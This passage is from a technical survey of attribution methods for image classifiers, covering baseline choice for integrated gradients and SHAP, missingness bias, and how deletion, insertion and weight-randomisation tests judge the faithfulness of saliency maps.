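Expected gradients (GradientSHAP), which Erion and colleagues introduced, averages over real photographs instead of noise. For a random training image x′ and a random number α between 0 and 1, its formula is

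EGᵢ = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ],

where E is the average over the draws. Sturmfels and colleagues give the rationale. Someone who doesn't know a pixel's value has no reason to assume it is 0, but can reasonably assume that it comes from the same distribution as the training data, which supervised learning takes for granted anyway. A pixel that happens to match one training image will differ from others, so it usually keeps some credit. The price is speed, because with the same number of samples the total converges more slowly than with a single baseline.

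Averaging can move the blind spot from black to mid-grey instead of removing it. If the classifier is a weighted sum, the gradient is a constant weight wᵢ, and the formula reduces to wᵢ × (xᵢ − the average of x′ᵢ). A pixel at exactly the average brightness therefore gets zero. If the average is 0.5 for every pixel, the "cat" classifier's attributions become 0.5, −1, 0 and 0.5, with the zero going to the third pixel, whose brightness is 0.5. In deeper networks, the gradients differ from draw to draw, so the cancellation is less exact.

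*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) also objects that expected gradients often attributes too much importance to irrelevant background. One possible reason is that a training image usually has a different background from the photograph, so the differences in pixel values there are large and even small gradients add up to a noticeable attribution.

### Marginal and conditional replacement

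SHAP raises the same question as a choice between two averages. Marginal replacement takes the hidden pixels from other images without regard to the visible ones,

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, x′_rest) ].

Conditional replacement uses only images that agree with the visible pixels,

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

Here x_S are the visible pixels, x′_rest are the hidden pixels' values in a randomly drawn image, and X is a random image. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two agree only when all features are independent, which neighbouring pixels never are.

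Marginal replacement produces combinations of values that don't exist. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where a person who has never married can be given the relationship "husband". With images of digits, the result is a digit with scattered pixels from other digits. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) argues that a network's output on such inputs is uncontrolled, so Shapley values computed from it can be wrong.

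Researchers tested marginal and conditional replacement on synthetic cases with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden value. In the 1% of cases that were outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. The model identified outliers with 100% accuracy, and the researchers counted an explanation as correct if those five features had the five largest Shapley values. Marginal replacement gave incorrect explanations for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, because mixing values from different cases breaks the correlations between features and so creates new outliers. Conditional replacement failed far less often. The experiment shows clearly that marginal replacement can mislead, but it used tabular data and a task that consisted of detecting broken correlations.

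Conditional replacement has the opposite fault. Suppose regions a, b and c of the toy example are each rare in the training photographs and unrelated to one another, and d is present exactly when b is. If d is visible and b is hidden, conditional replacement puts b back, because every photograph with d also has b. Region d can then complete the joint effect in b's place.

| Replacement | a | b | c | d |
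|---|---|---|---|---|
| marginal | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| conditional | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Region d now gets as much credit as b, although the classifier's formula doesn't contain d. Marginal replacement correctly gives d no credit, but it requires scoring images that contain d without b, and such images never occur.

Frye and colleagues see it as an advantage that conditional values credit unused features. A model that never receives a person's sex may still infer it from other columns, and conditional values reveal the dependence. They fine-tuned an income classifier to rely less on sex. Its predictions matched the original's on 98.5% of the data, yet the Shapley value for sex fell to zero with marginal replacement and hardly changed with conditional values. This is a good reason to prefer conditional values when looking for discrimination. But for a perfect classifier, the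 conditional v(S) is the probability of the label given the visible features, so the attributions describe the data and would be the same for any other perfect classifier.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue instead for marginal replacement, because in causal terms dropping a feature means setting it from outside. SHAP's theory uses conditional replacement, which its software approximates with marginal replacement. They consider the approximation right and the theory wrong. Kumar and colleagues think both choices have serious drawbacks, since conditional values require a model of how the features are related and marginal values require out-of-distribution inputs.

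For photographs, the conditional average is also hard to compute, because no two training images share more than a few exact pixel values. Frye and colleagues train a generative network to fill in the hidden pixels, or train a second classifier directly on partly hidden images. Inpainting, in which a network fills a hole with plausible content, is a practical form of the same idea, and the filled image looks natural. But a network given the front half of a dog may well fill in the back half. Hiding the back half then barely changes the score, even if the classifier uses it.

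### Painted regions and dropped patches

An unnatural fill harms some networks more than others. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels by painting them black for ResNet-50 and deleting them for ViT-S. A transformer doesn't need a fill because its later layers accept any number of patches.

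When Jain and colleagues blacked out a quarter of the photograph, ResNet-50's predictions largely lost any relation to what it showed. When they blacked out half, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes that resemble the pattern of black squares, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first. The transformer mostly kept its original prediction or moved to a related class. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias. It was about as strong when they used the dataset's mean colour or random colours instead of black. Blurring reduced the bias without removing it, but the researchers could still roughly recognise the objects in fully blurred photographs.

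They then ran LIME on both networks with 1,000 altered images per explanation and eight fill colours, and compared the highest-ranked patches for each pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed barely more than random ones. The transformer's explanations always agreed, but only because its patches were deleted instead of filled with a colour, so their agreement isn't evidence of faithfulness.

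This is a serious problem for LIME on convolutional networks because the LIME package hides about half the superpixels in a typical altered image, well over a quarter. By default, the package fills each hidden patch with that patch's mean colour, which preserves more of the picture than filling every patch with the same colour, so the bias may be smaller than in these tests.

To hide a superpixel, Jain and colleagues delete every patch it touches, which removes more of the image than intended. A patch can't be partly deleted, so the technique suits LIME and KernelSHAP but not integrated gradients, which needs partly faded images. For convolutional networks, they reduced the bias by retraining with half of each image's patches painted black, but the retrained network is a different one, so its map may not apply to the original. In general, a classifier can behave differently on altered images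 than on natural ones, so any method that relies on altered images can produce a misleading map.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

The recent paper *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* keeps the baseline and changes the path. It tests three paths with three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-18 network. It scores the maps with DiffID, which combines insertion and deletion scores, and a higher score is better.

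| Path | Zeros | Mean colour | Blur | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight line | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

For ordinary integrated gradients, switching the baseline from zeros to a blurred image nearly doubles the score. The spectral path depends much less on the baseline. The best baseline also differs by path, so a recommendation for one method may not apply to another. These rankings could change with a different test, because insertion and deletion tests also require choosing a fill for missing pixels.

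A second approach is to take the baseline from the opposite class. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* explains slides that contain tumours by comparing them with patches from slides that don't. It rejects random samples from the whole dataset because some would contain tumours too, and the comparison would then reveal little about what separates the classes. This approach needs a natural opposite class. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, any of the other 999 could supply the baseline, and the attributions would show only what separates the image's class from the one chosen.

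*FRInGe* (2026), which moves integrated gradients into a space of probability distributions, describes most earlier remedies as ways of averaging, constructing or weighting baselines. These methods reduce the dependence on any one baseline image, but someone still has to choose the set of baselines.

### Choosing a baseline for a question

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes having to name a baseline as an advantage, because doing so makes the question explicit. A baseline suits a question if it differs from the photograph in what the user is asking about and little else, and if the classifier can process it normally. A user asking whether a wolf classifier needs the snow could use the same photograph with grass in place of the snow. A user asking why it chose "wolf" over "husky" would do better with photographs of huskies in similar surroundings. A black image suits neither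 question because it removes the animal and the background together.

For SHAP, *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends marginal replacement for explaining the model itself and conditional replacement for explaining the wider system that produces the data. An auditor who wants to know whether a document classifier uses the identification codes needs marginal replacement, because conditional replacement could assign importance to a logo that the classifier ignores but that appears on the same forms. A radiologist who wants to know which visible signs carry information about a disease may prefer conditional replacement.

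A question such as "why did the model classify this as a wolf?" doesn't specify what to compare the image with, so several baselines are reasonable. The user can make separate maps with a black, a white and a blurred baseline. A region that ranks highly in only one map may owe its rank to that baseline. If it ranks highly in all three, the choice among these baselines doesn't explain its rank, and the region is worth testing directly.

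## Faithfulness tests that remove or restore pixels

The most common tests of faithfulness also replace pixels. A researcher hides the parts of an image that an attribution map ranks highest and measures the class score, which should fall quickly if the classifier relies on those parts. The choice of replacement pixels therefore affects these tests as well as the maps.

### Deletion and insertion

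To calculate a deletion score, the researcher sorts the pixels by attribution and replaces them with a fill such as black, grey or a blur, starting with the highest. The classifier scores the image after each replacement, and the deletion score is the average,

deletion = (1/N) Σ f(image with the top k pixels hidden), for k = 1, …, N.

This is the area under the curve of the class score, and a low value is good. Insertion starts from an image that contains only the fill and restores the pixels in the same order,

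insertion = (1/N) Σ f(fill with the top k pixels restored), for k = 1, …, N.

A high value is good here. Schinagl and colleagues define the scores this way and use probabilities for f. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) uses logits and sums the steps instead of averaging them, so scores from different papers may not be on the same scale.

In the four-region example, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all rank a first, b and c equal, and d last. The table gives the scores for this order and some others.

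| Order of regions | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| a, d, b, c | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| b, a, c, d | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| d, a, b, c | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| d, c, b, a | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The order a, d, b, c has a perfect deletion score, although it puts the unused region d ahead of b and c. Hiding a immediately drops the classifier's score to 0.10, and hiding more regions can't lower it further. Insertion penalises the mistake because the classifier's score reaches 0.90 only when a, b and c are all visible. A map does well on deletion if it puts first something the classifier can't do without, and on insertion if its top regions are enough to produce the class by themselves.

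Schinagl and colleagues point out that both scores depend only on the order of the pixels. The three methods give region a attributions of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.50, but these differences don't affect the scores, and neither would raising the attribution to 100.

The scores also depend on the classifier. The additive classifier 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.2b + 0.2c has the same SHAP map as the toy classifier, and the map's order is the best possible for both. But the additive classifier has a deletion score of 0.25 and an insertion score of 0.75, while the toy classifier has scores of 0.10 and 0.60. So if one network has a lower deletion score than another, its maps aren't necessarily more faithful.

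### Faithfulness correlation

Faithfulness correlation, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura introduced in 2020, takes the sizes of the attributions into account. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, write it as the correlation, over many sets I of pixels, between

Σ aᵢ for i in I, and f(x) − f(x with I hidden).

The test measures the correlation between the total attribution of the hidden pixels and the drop in the class score when they are hidden. A correlation of 1 means that the drop increases linearly with total attribution. Doubling every attribution leaves the correlation unchanged, so the test checks only the relative sizes of attributions.

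For the toy classifier, the best method depends on how many regions the researcher hides at a time.

| Sets of hidden regions | LIME, equal weights | SHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| every single region | 0.905 | 0.943 | 0.816 |
| every pair | 0.870 | 0.816 | 0.943 |
| all 16 combinations | 0.807 | 0.805 | 0.798 |

SHAP scores best in the first row, integrated gradients in the second and LIME in the third. The classifier, image and fill are the same in every row. No method could reach 1 in the third row, because that would require a classifier without joint effects.

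### Tests that resemble a method

LIME is guaranteed to score highest when the test covers all 16 combinations. If the 16 images are weighted equally, LIME fits the weighted sum with the smallest squared error on the same images the test uses, and this fit also maximises the correlation that the test measures.

Tests on photographs rarely match the method this closely, but they still resemble it. LIME and KernelSHAP fit their attributions to the classifier's outputs on images with some superpixels hidden. A deletion test that hides the same superpixels with the same fill measures how well the attributions predict the kind of data they were fitted to. Integrated gradients doesn't have this advantage, because it never runs the classifier on images with hidden superpixels. If it scored lower on such a test, that wouldn't show that it describes the classifier's behaviour on ordinary photographs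 any worse. Han and colleagues' results on tabular data fit this pattern.

### Scores on ImageNet

Prabhakaran and colleagues also tested the faithfulness of the methods they timed, again on ImageNet photographs, and averaged the results over the same three networks. The numbers after the ± signs are standard deviations.

| | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
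| Grad-CAM | 0.253 ± 0.180 | 0.685 ± 0.179 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.144 ± 0.182 | 0.435 ± 0.295 |
| KernelSHAP, superpixels | 0.223 ± 0.163 | 0.736 ± 0.173 |
| MorphoSHAP | 0.126 ± 0.130 | 0.876 ± 0.081 |

Integrated gradients scores better than KernelSHAP on deletion but worse on insertion. The results for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 each show this pattern. Across the study's five datasets, which include satellite, galaxy and tissue images, KernelSHAP always has the better insertion score, while integrated gradients has the better deletion score on three.

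This is probably because integrated gradients ranks pixels individually, and the highest-ranked ones are scattered. Covering scattered pixels quickly makes a photograph unlike the training images, so the class score may collapse whichever pixels are covered first. Restoring scattered pixels on a grey background doesn't produce a recognisable object until many have been restored, whereas restoring a few superpixels can reveal a whole face.

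The gap of 0.079 on deletion is less than half of either method's standard deviation on that test. These deviations measure variation between images, so the averages may still be precise, but KernelSHAP probably had the lower deletion score on many individual photographs. Changing the regions affected the score more than changing the method did. When Prabhakaran and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on regions from a simple brightness threshold instead of superpixels, its deletion score rose from 0.223 to 0.406.

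The researchers who ran this test also developed MorphoSHAP, the best method in the table, and the test suits it. They hide and restore each method's own units, which are shapes for MorphoSHAP and pixels for integrated gradients. Suppose an image has ten shapes and the highest-ranked one covers half of it. If the curve advances one shape at a time, half the image is visible after a tenth of the steps, while a pixel map would have restored only a tenth of the image. They also cover hidden shapes with the same grey that MorphoSHAP uses to calculate its attributions.

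For integrated gradients on ResNet-50, the deletion and insertion scores are both 0.138 ± 0.243 on the satellite images and both 0.187 ± 0.355 on the tissue images, which casts some doubt on the figures. Either the classifier gives nearly the same score to every partly covered image in these datasets, or the table contains an error. The ImageNet figures don't have this problem.

Guo and colleagues include LIME in their comparison. They tested 15 methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and ranked them on ten faithfulness tests.

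| | Faithfulness correlation | Deletion | Insertion | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.017 | 0.169 | 0.562 | 8.5 |
| KernelSHAP | −0.015 | 0.164 | 0.435 | 8.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.023 | 0.078 | 0.368 | 5.4 |
| DeepFaith | 0.031 | 0.106 | 0.577 | 3.3 |

Integrated gradients again has the best deletion score and the worst insertion score when compared with LIME and KernelSHAP. Guo and colleagues describe their image explanations as patch-level, so scattered pixels may not be the whole reason for the reversal.

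The settings put LIME and KernelSHAP at a serious disadvantage. Integrated gradients used 30 steps from a baseline of zeros, a reasonable number, but LIME and KernelSHAP had only ten samples per image, against a default of 1,000 in the LIME package. If they scored the 196 patches that the DeepFaith explainer uses, ten samples were too few to determine a separate weight for each patch. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how either method performs with normal settings. LIME still did surprisingly well on insertion, which suggests that a good insertion score doesn't require a carefully estimated map.

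The correlations are close to zero for every method, and the highest is 0.057, from a variant of Grad-CAM. Guo and colleagues used 50 sets of 3,136 pixels per image, each covering a sixteenth of the image. For a single image, 50 pairs of unrelated numbers would typically give a correlation of about 0.14, positive or negative. If the pixels in each set are scattered at random, every set contains roughly the same share of the object, which leaves little variation for the attributions to predict.

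DeepFaith's first place is unsurprising, because Guo and colleagues trained this learned explainer on maps that had passed a filter based on the same ten tests. They then trained it to maximise the correlation between total attribution and the fall in score. Schinagl and colleagues' explainer has the same advantage on deletion and insertion. A high score on the tests used in training shows that the training worked, but independent evidence of faithfulness has to come from other tests. The DeepFaith paper also reports identical results for two tasks, ImageNet with a transformer and retinal scans with EfficientNet, so at least one of those tables is wrong.

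### Rankings that change with the fill

Picard and colleagues varied the fill for deleted pixels while keeping the network, a ResNet-50, fixed. They computed deletion scores for over 15 attribution methods on more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Their 11 fills included zeros, the dataset's mean and median colours, a random colour, two kinds of noise, the image's own average colour and shuffled pixels. Two others scrambled the strengths or positions of the wave patterns that make up an image.

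The ranking by deletion changed greatly with the fill, so anyone who wanted to promote a particular method could look for a fill that favoured it. The ranking by insertion was much more stable. With a vision transformer instead of the ResNet-50, deletion was just as unreliable and insertion was somewhat less stable.

Picard and colleagues find that the problem occurs even in a classifier that is a weighted sum of pixels, so it is not specific to deep networks. They state two propositions about which methods minimise the deletion score of such a classifier.

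If hidden pixels are set to zero, hiding pixel i lowers the score by its weight times its value, wᵢxᵢ, so the best order hides the pixels with the largest products first. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline ranks pixels in this order. So do occlusion, which hides one part of the image at a time, and RISE, which averages the scores of randomly masked images.

In the second proposition, the fill adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel instead of replacing it. The noise averages 0.5, so altering pixel i changes the score by wᵢ/2 on average, whatever the pixel's value. Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal for this fill, because they rank pixels by weight.

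The proof of this second result has the wrong sign. Adding noise to a pixel with a large positive weight raises the score, so altering the pixels with the lowest weights first gives the lowest deletion score. The two-by-two "cat" classifier shows the difference, with weights 1, 2, 1 and −1 and pixel values 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.

| Order of pixels | Deletion score, zeros | Deletion score, added noise |
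|---|---|---|
| by weight times value (1, 3, 2, 4) | 0.625 | 3.25 |
| by weight, highest first (2, 1, 3, 4) | 1.00 | 3.50 |
| by weight, lowest first (4, 1, 3, 2) | 1.00 | 2.375 |

With added noise, the gradient's order is the worst of the three, not the best as stated in the proposition. The main conclusion still holds. No single map can be optimal for both fills, even for a classifier simple enough to know completely, because the best order depends on the products for one fill and on the weights alone for the other.

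### Why insertion looks stable

Insertion should depend on the fill as much as deletion does. Picard and colleagues looked for an explanation by measuring how far each altered image was from the nearest training image, using the network's internal features instead of the pixels.

They found that, on average, 80% of the insertion score comes from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score comes from images close to the training data. An insertion test starts with an image made entirely of fill, and a map gains most by making that image resemble the training data in as few steps as possible. The methods that do this quickly are much the same for every fill, which would explain the stable ranking. The stability is therefore weak evidence that the ranking reflects faithfulness, because it may mostly show how the network responds to out-of-distribution images.

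An image that contains only fill should also not produce a confident prediction. Picard and colleagues gave several such images to a ResNet-50, and it confidently predicted a class for most of them.

### Retraining the network

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed remove and retrain (ROAR), which avoids unfamiliar images by retraining the network. A researcher hides the highest-ranked pixels in the training images, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports that several attribution methods did about as well as a random ranking in this test.

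Retraining weakens the test because it produces a different classifier. Suppose that a wolf classifier relies on snow and a faithful map highlights the snow. If the snow is removed from every photograph, a retrained network can learn to recognise the animals instead. Its accuracy then stays high, so the faithful map scores poorly. The test measures whether the remaining pixels contain information about the label, even if the original network never used that information.

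Poolpol and colleagues describe a later approach, ROAD, which Rong and colleagues published in 2022. It addresses the distortion that fixed fill values cause and tries to keep the altered images in distribution. If a fill achieves this, the researcher can test the original classifier without retraining it.

### A fill made for one network

Such a fill is hard to find. Picard and colleagues measured how much information each fill removes, using the fall in the logits, and how far it pushes images from the training data. No existing fill did well on both, and the fills that removed more information generally pushed images further from the training data.

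Inpainting doesn't solve the problem, because it can restore the evidence that deletion should remove. It can also add evidence, for example by replacing a husky with more snow when the classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. In one published example, the top pixels were entirely random in one map and more structured in another, but inpainting rebuilt the same content in both cases, so the deletion test could not distinguish the maps.

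They propose a separate fill for each network, designed so that the last layer receives only zeros and the logits depend on its biases alone. An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength r and a phase φ, which sets its position. They keep the strengths at the dataset's average, which makes the result look more natural, and search for the phases that minimise

‖h(r, φ)‖²,

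where h is the list of numbers that enters the last layer. The resulting image doesn't depend on the photograph, so it can't leak information about it. In their measurements, it removes information more efficiently than the usual fills while staying closer to the training data.

The proposal improves the compromise but doesn't remove it. Pasting part of a fixed image into a photograph still breaks the photograph's structure. The search for the phases may stop at a poor solution, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge. The fill looks very different from one network to the next, so a comparison between networks would change the fill along with the classifier. The paper's two measures can't establish that tests using the new fill rank attribution methods correctly, since nobody knows the correct ranking for a ResNet-50.

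### Combining the two scores

A deletion test's result depends on the order in which pixels are removed and the fill that replaces them. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff tried in 2024 to separate these two effects. According to Picard and colleagues, the three found that the rankings of six attribution methods varied with the fill, and proposed a score called symmetric relevance gain to make the rankings consistent. This score is the insertion score minus the deletion score. Pihlgren and Främling use a similar measure, the gap between the results of covering the lowest-ranked pixels first and covering the highest-ranked first.

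The subtraction compares two orders under the same fill, so if the fill lowers the class score by the same amount whichever pixels it covers, that amount cancels. In Blücher and colleagues' tests, the combined score made the rankings more consistent. But Picard and colleagues repeated the tests with 12 methods and 10 fills and found the combined score as unstable as deletion and insertion. They suggest that the earlier tests left out the fills that remove the most information.

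Subtracting also doesn't settle whether KernelSHAP or integrated gradients does better. Using the ImageNet averages, KernelSHAP does better in Prabhakaran and colleagues' study, with a difference of 0.51 against 0.29 for integrated gradients. It does slightly worse in Guo and colleagues' study, with 0.27 against 0.29, but there it had only ten samples.

### A case from breast scans

Poolpol and colleagues found similar problems when they tested maps for a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and no lesion. They didn't include LIME, SHAP or integrated gradients, but they included a random order of patches, which shows how quickly the score falls when a map contains no information. The table gives deletion scores for four ways of hiding a patch. Attention masking removes the patch from the transformer's calculations, so it needs no fill. Gradient attention rollout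 combines the transformer's attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| | Black | White | Scan's minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the maps score almost the same as a random order, and HiResCAM scores slightly worse. All the scores are close to 0.33, the average for a three-class model that ignores the scan. The network's output apparently stops depending on the scan as soon as a few patches are black, wherever they are. With attention masking, all three maps clearly beat the random order.

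Poolpol and colleagues conclude that fixed fill values leave the methods close to random, but their results support this more for black than for white, where Grad-CAM still clearly beats the random order. Both values were also more extreme than usual because they lay outside the range of intensities in the test scans. Filling with each scan's minimum intensity separated the methods well.

They also warn against comparing maps that explain one class with maps that aren't specific to any class. Some attention maps show only where a transformer gathers information, regardless of what it predicts. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random order. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from being specific to one class. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients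 also explain a chosen class, so they would have the same advantage over plain attention maps.

The study used 116 test scans and one model with 57% accuracy. This is enough to show that the way patches are hidden can decide the outcome, but not to recommend a method for other networks.

### What a fair comparison has to report

A deletion score measures only how quickly one classifier's output falls as a particular fill covers an image in a particular order. If map A beats map B with several unrelated fills, and both rank the same regions, A's order is better at finding pixels that change the output. This comparison helps when choosing between two settings of one method, but it doesn't show whether the attributions have the right sizes or whether the classifier relies on the same pixels when nothing is hidden.

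If a test separates other maps from a random order but fails to separate one map, there is good reason to distrust that map. If it separates none of them, as with the black patches, the test itself may be at fault.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| fill used in the test and in each method | a shared fill can favour a method |
| units, and share of the image hidden at each step | one large region can restore half a photograph |
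| samples or steps for each method | ten samples are too few to judge LIME |
| class and type of class score | logits and probabilities give different curves |
| scores for a random order of the same units | some fills ruin the prediction wherever they go |
| differences between methods on each image | spreads between images can exceed the gap in averages |

The random order has to use the same units as the map, because scattered pixels and whole superpixels damage an image at different rates. Neither Prabhakaran and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues report results for a random order, so their tables can't show how much of integrated gradients' low deletion score comes from choosing the right pixels and how much would result from removing scattered pixels in any order.

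## Tests on models whose evidence is known

Nobody knows exactly which pixels a network relies on after training on ordinary photographs, so nobody can check whether deletion and insertion scores rank the attribution methods correctly. Some researchers avoid this problem by designing tests whose correct result they know in advance. Some destroy what a network has learned, after which its attribution maps should change. Others plant a cue in the training images and make sure the network uses it, so a faithful map has to highlight the cue.

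### Randomising weights and labels

An edge detector can produce a convincing map because it outlines the object in a photograph. But it doesn't use the classifier, so its map can't help anyone find the classifier's faults. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether attribution methods have the same problem.

The weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and compares the maps of the same image before and after. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights block by block, from the output back towards the pixels, and also one layer at a time. The label test trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. This network has to memorise the labels. It reaches over 95% accuracy on the training images but does no better than chance on new ones. If both networks produce similar maps, the maps can't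 explain what the first network learned about how images relate to labels.

They ran the weight test on an Inception network trained on ImageNet, and both tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared maps using several measures. Spearman rank correlation is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They calculated it with and without the signs of the attributions. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch, and another measure compares the directions of their edges.

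Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU unit, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random.

The result for integrated gradients depended on the measure. In a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of the network had been given random weights. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high if Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the attributions, but with the signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. In the label test, the signs also changed while the digits remained visible. An analyst could easily mistake such a map for a real explanation.

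The outline remains because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the product still contains the picture even if the gradients are random. The two-by-two "cat" classifier is an example of this when the baseline is black.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Trained weights | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
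| Integrated gradients, trained | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Random weights | −1.5 | −1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, random | −1.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Without signs, both maps put the pixels in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. With signs, it is −0.33.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that integrated gradients passes the weight randomization test if the attributions keep their signs. This is a good defence of the signed attributions, but it doesn't cover heat maps of absolute values, which may mostly show the photograph itself.

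### LIME and SHAP under randomisation

Adebayo and colleagues didn't test LIME or SHAP. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) applied the weight test to all the methods it compared, using a simple network and synthetic images. Every method passed, because the maps degraded completely once all the weights were random. But results from one simple network are little evidence about large ones.

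The case for expecting LIME and KernelSHAP to pass is stronger, because both calculate attributions from the class scores of altered images. If random weights change how the scores respond to hidden regions, the attributions change too. But the segmentation depends only on the photograph, and the LIME package outlines superpixels even if their positive weights are tiny. The package could therefore still draw neat outlines along object edges for a random network, and a reader who saw only the picture might find it plausible.

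### Objections to the randomisation tests

In some images, a trained network and a random one should have similar maps. A digit is the only thing in an MNIST image, so even a random network's score depends mostly on the pixels of the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task therefore distorts the results. If S(x; M) is the map of image x for network M, they would measure the effect of training as

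Λ(x) = Σ P(t | x) × [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)],

where the sum runs over different tasks t, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. Testing only on ordinary tasks leaves out those where the two maps should clearly differ.

In one test, researchers added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another test, they put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the photographs determined the label. In their examples, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and both gave visibly different maps for random networks.

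Guided backpropagation can therefore depend on the model, even though it failed the original test. But its maps barely changed on ordinary photographs, so this result doesn't make it safe to use on them. Yona and Greenfeld showed examples instead of measuring the agreement, and they didn't test LIME, SHAP or integrated gradients. They concluded more broadly that the randomisation test may be too weak to separate the many methods that pass it.

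Binder and colleagues object to using the test to rank methods. They found that guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did badly on it but clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients in an occlusion test that replaced highly ranked regions with blurred copies.

One is that noisy maps get good scores. For two patches A and B from the same place in two maps, SSIM is

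[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)],

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, so if their variances are large compared with C₂, the whole product is close to zero. The test treats low similarity as success, so a program that draws random dots would do extremely well. Integrated gradients may owe part of its good score to its own speckle.

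The other reason is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact. In a residual network, skip connections carry a copy of the signal past each block. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were clearly correlated. Near a given image, they approximate the score as

f ≈ A + B,

where only A depends on the randomised weights. A method that satisfies linearity, as integrated gradients does, gives the sum of the maps for A and B, and the map for B must stay the same. A map that changed completely would be less faithful.

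Networks without skip connections have a milder version of this problem. Suppose one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, and random weights give the more active group a positive total effect on the next unit. The less active group then has at most about a 3% chance of having a larger total effect. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers therefore tend to stay prominent in the maps.

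These mathematical arguments are better evidence than the mismatch, since the result of an occlusion test depends on what replaces the hidden pixels. Five of the six researchers helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the methods that score poorly on the randomisation test. They still agree with Adebayo and colleagues that a map should respond to the network's weights, but they recommend using the test as a pass-or-fail check and not comparing the scores of methods that pass.

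### A revised weight test

In *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), Hedström and colleagues proposed two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT), which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) presents again. One of them, Smooth MPRT, averages each method's maps over several noisy copies of the image before comparing them, so that speckle affects the result less.

Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps directly. It randomises all the weights at once and checks whether the map becomes more complex, measured by its entropy. To calculate this, one sorts the attributions into ranges and takes

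H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of pixels in range k. If 90% of the pixels fall into one range and the rest into another, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If they are spread evenly over ten ranges, it is 3.32 bits. A trained network should give a more orderly map than a random one, so a rise in entropy is a good sign.

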